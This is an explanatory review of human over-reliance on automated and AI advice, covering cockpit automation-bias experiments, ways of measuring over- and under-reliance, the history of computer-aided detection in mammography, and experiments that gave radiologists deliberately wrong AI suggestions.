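# Over-reliance on AI advice in radiology, legal research and clinical triage

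## What over-reliance on automated advice is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on automated advice means following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong. It can occur wherever software advises and a trained person decides. For example, a radiologist may examine a mammogram (a breast X-ray) on which a program has marked suspicious spots, a lawyer may ask a chatbot for precedents and then sign the brief, and a triage nurse, who sorts emergency patients by urgency, may see a suggested urgency level beside the patient's symptoms. Hospitals and courts count on these professionals to catch the machine's mistakes, but the professionals sometimes accept mistakes they would not have made working alone.

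Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits were the first to ask how often that happens and whether it outweighs the help the machine gives in other cases. Most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### The terms, and where authors disagree about them

Automation bias is giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, either against other evidence or in place of it. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. Experimenters cannot observe either directly, but they can count errors. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine advised it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no warning appeared. Under-reliance is the opposite of over-reliance and means rejecting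 or discounting advice that is right.

Researchers draw the line between automation bias and complacency in different places. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applies the term to both kinds of error, whenever people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, the pilot who missed the oil pressure shows automation bias, though researchers who study the monitoring of machines would more often call the same lapse complacency. Clinical authors tend to define automation bias more narrowly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis by Sánchez (2026), defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. This definition fits omission errors badly, because in those cases the machine has made no recommendation to accept.

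Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no general agreement on what "complacency" is or how to measure it, and they object that the word blames the operator for what may be a defect of the tool. They describe how omission errors can occur without excessive trust. A tool that produces many false prompts takes up the operator's time, so the operator searches the rest of the material less thoroughly. Or the operator sees a doubtful sign, waits to see whether the tool will flag it, and lets it pass when no prompt appears, although the same operator working alone would have acted on it to be safe. If such mechanisms are at work, warning operators against complacency will do little to prevent these errors.

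Alberdi and colleagues also set out two terms from the researcher Meyer that leave motives aside. "Compliance" is acting on a warning, and "reliance", in Meyer's narrow sense, is taking no action because the system has given no warning. Undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors. Most later writers use "reliance" for both compliance and reliance.

Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after regular use of a tool. It is easy to confuse with over-reliance, but it appears when people work without the tool rather than when the tool gives them wrong advice. Pilots were again an early concern. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) described research indicating that heavy reliance on cockpit automation can erode the thinking skills pilots need in unexpected situations. In medicine, Sánchez's search found direct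 evidence of deskilling in only one study, which examined colonoscopy.

### What the cockpit research found

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came from a desktop flight simulation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly it for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people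 detected the failures very efficiently whatever the pattern of reliability, so the failures were not too hard to see.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for two errors in using automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the people left in charge.

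Their point about false alarms rests on arithmetic that designers often overlook. Suppose a warning system has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of those who do not). Among 1,000 patients of whom ten are ill, it flags nine of the ill and 99 of the healthy. Because the disease is rare, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, and staff who begin to ignore them are responding to what they see. A system with high sensitivity and specificity can therefore still lead its users to disregard it.

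Misuse occurred among professional pilots as well as volunteers. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. Yet they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

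### An experiment with and without the aid

When a pilot shuts down an engine in error, we can't tell what the pilot would have done without the display. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work she and colleagues published in 1999, describes an experiment that could answer that question for a simpler task. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. The eight flights included 100 events that needed attention.

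Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt for six events that needed one, and for the other six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. The other 40 students worked from the instruments alone.

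Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of its six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

And yet the students with the aid did better overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
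|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. The aid added about eleven correct responses where it worked and reduced them by about six where it failed. Both effects matter, but reports of the experiment often mention only the reduction.

The students with the aid followed its mistakes even though they underrated it, estimating that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Blind faith therefore describes their behaviour poorly. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks (the correlation was 0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omissions). That fits Skitka's suggestion, reported by Aviation Today, that people make less effort when working with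 a machine, as they do in a group, where each member expects the others to do some of the work. A questionnaire filled in afterwards is weak evidence of cause, though, because students who had relied on the aid may simply have been reporting that they had.

Skitka concluded that the omission errors arise from the presence of an automated aid, not from general carelessness. The comparison supports that conclusion but does not show that machines have a special effect, because no group received advice from a person. Sánchez describes a later study in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what is called automation bias may be a general weakness in how people take advice.

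Training, prompts and a second crew member did little to prevent errors in a follow-up with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Some students were told in training that they must verify every directive, some also learned about the two kinds of error, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each directive. None of these measures changed the number of omission errors. Only training affected commission errors, and students still obeyed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives.

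All of these results come from undergraduates at a computer, with nothing at stake and an aid that failed on 12% of events. The sizes of the effects do not carry over to a hospital, but researchers there can use the same design, comparing how people handle the same events with and without the aid.

### Trust and attention

Those students could have a low opinion of the aid and still follow it often because trust and reliance are different things. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on AI advice still draws on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, influenced by trust but also by workload, self-confidence and the effort it takes to use the tool or to do without it.

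Later studies of AI advice mostly use "trust calibration" to mean matching how far one relies on a tool to how reliable it is on the case at hand. Lee and See divide the idea into calibration, resolution and specificity. They define calibration as the match between trust and the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability; someone who trusts a poor system and an excellent one almost equally has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A doctor can have the right average opinion of a program and still trust it too much on unusual patients, if the program performs worse on them and the doctor's trust does not drop.

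A trusting disposition is a poor predictor of who will over-rely. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of a system whose reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances.

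Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together the literatures on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly treated them as separate problems. They explain both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, as in the 1993 experiment, and the operator shifts attention to where it seems most needed. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, because a person who has a ready-made answer may not look at contradictory evidence, or may look without taking it in. This explains why the two terms are hard to distinguish in practice. On this account, the problem is also less a matter of character, and experts show it as well as novices.

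### Why people miss the errors of a reliable machine

An attention-based explanation of over-reliance predicts that people will check better machines less. If checking one piece of advice takes a minute and the tool is wrong once in ten cases, a person who checks everything finds an error every ten minutes on average. If the tool is wrong once in a thousand cases, finding one error takes almost 17 hours. Skipping the check then saves time on nearly every occasion, and the person may never hear about the exception. That can be a reasonable policy for a spell-checker. It probably isn't for a missed tumour or a false statement to a court, because the harm from one such error far outweighs 17 hours of work, but in both cases the person checking rarely finds anything wrong from day to day.

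Even people who keep checking an AI's advice will catch a smaller share of its mistakes when those mistakes are rare. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. People miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare than when they are common, because they give up each search sooner and are less willing to judge that an ambiguous shape is a target. The same effect occurs when baggage screeners look for weapons and radiologists look for cancers.

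The catch rate, the share of a tool's errors that its users catch, can fall without harm increasing. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch 60, so 40 get through. An improved version makes ten errors in the same number of cases, and its users, now out of practice at finding errors, catch two. The catch rate has dropped from 60% to 20%, but the number of errors that get through has also dropped, from 40 to eight. Whether real tools follow this pattern has to be measured case by case.

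### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest statistic is the share of decisions on which the person and the machine agree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experimental study of how people judge their own competence when an AI advises them, calls this the agreement fraction. It is misleading on its own. If a person is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 90%, with unrelated errors, they will agree on 78% of questions even if the person never looks at the AI's answers. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, makes the same objection to counting how often people follow correct advice, because the count does not distinguish people who weighed the advice from people who already had the same answer.

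The remedy is to record what the person thinks before the advice arrives. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the procedure, which comes from work by Schemmer and colleagues. The person answers, then sees the AI's answer, then answers again. Two kinds of case are informative, those where the person was right and the AI wrong and those where the person was wrong and the AI right:

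| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct reliance on the AI |

Two rates follow:

over-reliance = (right at first, wrong after wrong advice) ÷ (all cases right at first that then met wrong advice)

under-reliance = (wrong at first, still wrong after right advice) ÷ (all cases wrong at first that then met right advice)

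Papers usually report one minus over-reliance, called relative self-reliance (RSR), and one minus under-reliance, called relative AI reliance (RAIR). Neither rate is enough alone, because a person who always follows the AI's advice has an under-reliance of zero, and a person who never follows it has an over-reliance of zero. One rate can also change without the other. *Explain To Decide* reports that in the study by Schemmer and colleagues, showing people explanations of the AI's advice affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

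*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies of human decisions with AI advice, found three different conceptions of reliance in common use and clear gaps in what studies of practical applications measure. Many studies still use agreement rates, partly because these don't require people to give an answer before they see the advice. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) had to calibrate a simulation of nurses' errors on agreement and switching rates from online workers who were predicting the outcomes of speed dates. In one of those data sets, workers' final answers matched those of a model with 50% accuracy 64% of the time and those of a model with 80% accuracy 66% of the time. That looks like very low resolution in Lee and See's sense, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the agreement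 was coincidence.

The first answer matters because measuring over-reliance requires knowing what the person would have decided without the advice. Experimenters therefore have to observe that person, or comparable people, working alone. They can collect a first answer before giving the advice, as above, although committing to an answer may itself make people harder to sway. They can have the same person judge the same cases twice, weeks apart, once with the tool and once without. Or, like Skitka, they can compare a group that has the aid with one that does not, which reliably estimates the average effect but does not identify which individual errors the aid caused.

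Court records and incident reports provide none of this. When a lawyer files a brief that cites a hallucinated case, one that a language model invented, the filing shows that the lawyer accepted wrong output. It does not show how carefully the same lawyer checks citations from a human assistant, or how many other lawyers received invented cases and deleted them. Incidents can establish that a failure occurs and what its consequences are, but not how often it occurs, because nobody has counted the times someone caught the error.

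### When a person who over-relies still gains

Over-reliance and a net benefit can occur together, as they did for Skitka's students, and a small calculation gives the condition. Take an invented image reader who is right on 85% of cases alone. With AI advice the reader is right on 95% of the cases where the AI is right and on 45% of those where it is wrong. Suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time. Then the accuracy of the pair is

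0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.90

In 1,000 cases, the reader gains 90 correct answers on the 900 where the AI is right, loses 40 on the 100 where it is wrong, and ends with 900 correct instead of 850. (The invented figures are close to those of Skitka's students, who were right on about 84% of events without the aid, on 94% when it was right and on 47% when it was silent or wrong.)

Let *u* stand for accuracy alone, *r* for accuracy when the AI is right and *w* for accuracy when it is wrong. The pair does exactly as well as the person alone when the AI's accuracy is

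(*u* − *w*) ÷ (*r* − *w*) = (0.85 − 0.45) ÷ (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.80

The advice helps this reader on average if the AI is right more than 80% of the time, and does harm if the AI is right less often than that. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the combined accuracy of the reader and the AI would fall to 82.5%.

The break-even point lies below the reader's own 85%, so an AI slightly less accurate than the reader would still be useful. If the reader is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and if right advice never spoils a right answer and wrong advice never corrects a wrong one, then this reader's over-reliance is 40 ÷ 85, or 47%, and under-reliance is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The reader therefore switches to the AI's answer in 67% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 47% of those where it is wrong, which shows some ability, though a poor one, to tell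 right advice from wrong. Tajima's formula for the joint error of clinician and AI has the clinician follow the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, so the break-even point is exactly the clinician's own accuracy.

The calculation treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are. If the 90 cases gained are mostly healthy patients spared a second appointment and the 40 lost are mostly missed cancers, the increase in accuracy is not a reason to use the tool. The 40 are also different patients from the 90. The calculation also assumes that the reader behaves the same way however accurate the AI is, which the research on complacency gives reason to doubt. If years with a dependable AI led the reader to check less, so that accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell from 45% to 25%, the break-even point would rise to about 86%, and the pair's accuracy with the 90% AI would fall to 88%. That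 would still be better than the reader working alone, but wrong advice would lose 60 cases in every 1,000 instead of 40.

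## Computer-aided detection in mammography, 1998 to 2018

Mammography was the first area of radiology where machine advice became routine. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader. In 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By 2008 they used it on 74% of screening mammograms covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Researchers studied CAD in experiments that compared readings with and without the marks, and also in ordinary clinics, but the two kinds of study answer different questions.

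### How CAD marked a mammogram

Early CAD systems searched for features that engineers had specified by hand. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes how one system, Second Look, worked. An operator fed the X-ray films into a laser scanner, and the program searched the scans for two signs of cancer, masses and clusters of microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium). To find clusters, the program intensified small bright spots, separated them from the background by comparing their brightness with that of the surrounding area, and analysed their shapes. It kept clusters of more than three specks, each within 3 mm of another. To find masses, it filtered a coarser version of the image to bring out bright, roughly round regions, and compared their size and shape with reference values. It then considered all the candidates from one woman's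 images together and kept those most likely to be malignant. The radiologist got a paper printout with rectangles around the clusters and ellipses around the masses.

Under the approved instructions, the radiologist first read the films and decided whether the woman needed further tests. The radiologist looked at the printout only after making that decision, and then went back to the marked places. If there were no marks, no second look was necessary. CAD used in this order should only add findings, and FDA stated that it did not increase the potential for missed lesions. R2 Technology, which made the rival ImageChecker, wrote in its user manual that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" that the device had failed to mark. But the order depended on the radiologist's discipline, because with Second Look the operator put the printout in the case folder before the reading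 began.

### Approval and payment

The FDA approved ImageChecker, the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammography, on 26 June 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported studies in which the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. CAD was also a potential cheap substitute for a second radiologist. The FDA estimated that having two people read each mammogram increased sensitivity by 5 to 15%, but few American clinics did this.

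The evidence for Second Look shows how such estimates could miss a harmful effect. Its makers collected earlier mammograms that radiologists had judged normal or benign in women later found to have cancer. They counted how many of the overlooked cancers the program marked, and reduced that number according to how many of three panel radiologists had recommended further tests when reading without marks. They estimated that the program would reduce missed cancers by at least 26%, but no radiologist in the study had read a film with CAD. In a second study, ten radiologists read 3,946 mammograms and recommended further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and for 20 more afterwards. Because this design measures only what the marks add to a completed reading, it cannot show whether radiologists who expect marks read less carefully to begin with.

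Insurance payment did more than approval to spread CAD. Medicare began to pay extra for it after pressure from Congress. DOTmed's *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* reported that CAD use on film mammograms in Medicare rose from about 5% in 2001 to 27% in 2003. The extra payment was $17.14 per mammogram in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). By 2015 Americans were spending over $400 million a year on CAD.

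### Cancers that CAD failed to mark

In a British trial, 50 readers (30 consultant radiologists, the rest radiographers and breast clinicians) judged 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. The readers' average sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly. But ImageChecker missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it misses one.

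*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. In nine of the cancer cases CAD had marked nothing, and in another eleven it had marked only the wrong places. Twenty readers from an earlier trial judged the set with CAD. Nobody told them that it was now missing two-thirds of the cancers, instead of the roughly 30% they were used to. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were just hard, the researchers gave the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

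| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The gap between readers with and without CAD is largest on the unmarked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues interpret these misses as omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when their aid gave no prompt. Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to class six as probably undetectable. Even with those six excluded, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

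The comparison is weaker because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The table suggests that the groups differed in some general way. The readers with CAD did worse even on correctly marked cancers, by nine percentage points, and better on normal cases, as they would if they were more reluctant to recall anyone. Neither the nine-point gap nor the overall difference in specificity was statistically significant. If that reluctance also accounts for nine of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, the missing marks would account for about 16.

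Readers also had reason to treat a film without marks as probably normal. Suppose that 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, and that CAD marks 90% of cancers and leaves 27% of healthy women's films unmarked. These rates are close to those Alberdi and colleagues give for ImageChecker. About 7,300 women then have marked films, including 45 with cancer, and about 2,700 have unmarked films, including five with cancer. A mark raises the chance of cancer only from 5 in 1,000 to about 6, while the absence of marks lowers it to about 2. The absence of marks is therefore more informative than a mark, though the designers intended readers to use only the marks.

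That inference had worked in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly or dismissed doubtful signs because CAD had not marked them, and they thought both likely. Readers who dismissed such signs were using CAD to interpret findings, which its makers did not design it to do.

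### Stronger and weaker readers

CAD had opposite effects within the earlier trial, although the average was unchanged. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial's data on 50 readers and 60 cancers. They scored each reader's unaided skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for someone who recalls women at random and one for someone who makes no mistakes. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They used regression to estimate how the effect of CAD varied with skill and difficulty.

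CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the six most skilled readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones. It gave little help with the difficult cancers, where readers most needed it, because it had correctly marked only four of them, compared with 37 of the easier ones.

The finding about the best readers is fragile because it rests on about 13 lost cancers in some 90 readings, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects were. The six best readers were also picked for their high unaided scores, which were partly luck, so they would tend to score lower on another reading anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity, but with so few readers it remains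 possible. If missing marks were to blame, one would expect an effect when the cancers CAD had marked correctly and those it had not were analysed separately, but the researchers found no significant effect. They called the analysis exploratory, but it does show that an average effect of zero is poor evidence that readers ignored the marks.

### Two comparisons in American practice

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 screening mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Radiologists there then recalled about three more women in every 100, and biopsies rose by 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but there were only 156 cancers among the women screened with CAD, and the increase could easily have been due to chance.

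Critics could fault that study for its early date and old film technology. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about 496,000 of them with CAD. They found that CAD did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers detected, even when they left out each radiologist's first year with it.

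| Measure | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Lehman and colleagues also found that the 107 radiologists who worked sometimes with CAD and sometimes without it caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. This is the clinical result that looks most like over-reliance, and because the same radiologists worked both ways, the gap can't be explained by different people using the tool. But nobody assigned the mammograms at random to be read with or without CAD, and radiologists may have used CAD more on difficult ones. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because the result came from a subgroup.

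Gromet's comparison of single readings with and without CAD was more favourable, finding higher sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls (reported in AuntMinnie, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, 2008). Fenton's team then analysed 1.6 million mammograms from seven states and again found lower specificity with CAD, and similar sensitivity for invasive cancer (reported by Yee, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, 2011). The large randomised trial of the period, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It had no group in which one reader worked alone, so it did not test whether CAD improves a single reader's performance.

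### Why CAD did not improve accuracy

The most obvious possible cause is the number of false marks. ImageChecker placed about two marks on the average case, nearly all of them on healthy tissue. Even if CAD found one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, which Lehman and colleagues call the most optimistic view, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who act on too many of these marks will recall more healthy women, as happened at Fenton's seven facilities. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test with 19 radiologists, cancers identified rose from 32% to 42% of readings with CAD, and recalls of women without cancer rose from 17% to 24%. False marks cannot explain Lehman's results in the same way, because recalls were no higher with CAD in that study.

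Radiologists can also learn to disregard CAD marks, including correct ones. Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago had eight radiologists read 300 cases, check the CAD marks and then rate the cases again. Diagnostic Imaging reported that they dismissed 70% of the correct marks, and were twice as likely to do so when CAD had marked a cancer in only one of the two views that showed it. Other evidence suggests that radiologists did act on some marks. Lehman and colleagues found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, with CAD than without it (1.2 cases per 1,000 against 0.9). This cancer often shows up as calcifications, which CAD marked best.

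The remaining explanation is that readers took unmarked areas to be safe. Alberdi's experiment supports this, as does a reader study described in the medical news outlet Patient Care. Readers in that study found 82.7% of the cancers that CAD marked when they worked without it and 83.1% when they used it, but the share they found of the cancers CAD did not mark fell from 37.4% to 30.1%.

Fenton's and Lehman's clinical data can't separate these explanations, because neither team knew which cancers CAD had marked. A small change in overall sensitivity could mean that readers ignored CAD, or that it helped them with some cancers and hurt them with others. Any drop in sensitivity from readers trusting CAD when it left a cancer unmarked would also be hard to detect. If CAD marked 85% of cancers and the differences in the Patient Care figures held for all of them, overall sensitivity would fall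 by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The margin of error around Lehman's estimate for readings with CAD is about twice that.

Only experiments that record CAD's marks on each case can show whether radiologists dismissed the marks or were falsely reassured by CAD, and such experiments have found both. They can't show how often each happened in clinics, where cancers are far rarer than in a test set and radiologists may behave differently. The evidence that CAD brought little or no benefit in American practice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that over-reliance was the reason.

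### The end of separate payment

The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) is adapted from Fenton's commentary on Lehman's results. Medicare later stopped paying extra for CAD. Siemens Healthineers' *Breast Imaging Coding and Payment Guide 2019* (2019) explains that, for 2018, Medicare replaced its mammography billing codes with codes that include CAD "when performed". A clinic now receives the same amount whether or not it uses the software. The FDA moved ImageChecker into a lower risk class in 2020. The rule for that class, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, requires makers to show that a device improves readers' performance and to describe situations in which it may fail.

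Present deep-learning tools learn which image features matter by training on large numbers of mammograms with known outcomes, rather than having engineers specify what a suspicious cluster looks like. Their output also differs from that of older tools. Intelerad's *Displaying CAD Marks on Mammography Images* describes, for example, how ProFound AI gives a percentage for its confidence that each finding is malignant, and another for the case as a whole. A clinic can use the case score to sort mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, and some recent screening trials have used such scores to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram.

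## Experiments that give radiologists wrong AI suggestions

To study how radiologists respond to mistakes by tools newer than CAD, researchers have shown them images with suggestions from a real or pretended AI and arranged for a known share of the suggestions to be wrong.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from an experiment published in 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them.

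The radiologists rated each mammogram on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which describes how suspicious a breast image looks. Categories 1 and 2 mean that the image is normal or shows something harmless. Category 3 means probably benign and usually leads to another scan within months. Category 4 means suspicious and category 5 means highly suggestive of cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy. An error of one category therefore hardly matters between 1 and 2, but can affect whether the patient has a biopsy if it is between 3 and 4.

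The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. People's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
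|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

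The table does not strictly measure how often readers over-relied on the AI, because nobody read these mammograms without its suggestions. Each reader's two figures also come from different images, and the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points, but it could explain part of it.

Sánchez warns against applying the figures to practice, because the tool was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the test cases. These conditions could bias the result in either direction. Readers who keep seeing errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would with a tool that seldom fails. But no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them readier to accept the tool's suggestions.

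Measuring only BI-RADS categories may also miss part of the effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of invented cases with estimates of cancer risk. Wrong estimates changed the trainees' recommendations for patient care more than the categories they assigned.

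### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Several of Dratsch's team also worked on a larger online experiment with 92 radiologists. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, showed each radiologist 15 mammograms with a separate AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

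These radiologists had to press a button to see the suggestion, and they didn't press it for 16% of the mammograms. They were right 61% of the time when they hadn't looked at the suggestion and 65% when they had. The 61% is a poor substitute for unaided accuracy, because the radiologists chose when to look, but the small difference suggests that the advice helped them little overall. The pretend AI was right on 73% of the breasts, so they would have scored better by copying it every time.

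The radiologists performed worse than the AI partly because they also rejected good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. In 46% of the ratings that were too high, the radiologist had seen a correct suggestion and chosen a higher category anyway. The same group showed both over-reliance and under-reliance in one sitting. Most were not mammography specialists. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used CAD or AI.

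Radiologists can also be more skeptical of an AI's opinion than of a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, examined second readers who saw a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Their final accuracy was still lower after an AI opinion (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

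A conference poster, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), pools five experiments on mammograms, chest X-rays and MRI. The odds of a correct answer were 4.89 times as high when the AI's advice was correct as when it was wrong. At that ratio, readers who are right 80% of the time with correct advice would be right about 45% of the time with wrong advice. The margin of error runs from 2.14 to 11.18, so the pooled figure is only a rough estimate.

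### Comparisons with unaided reading

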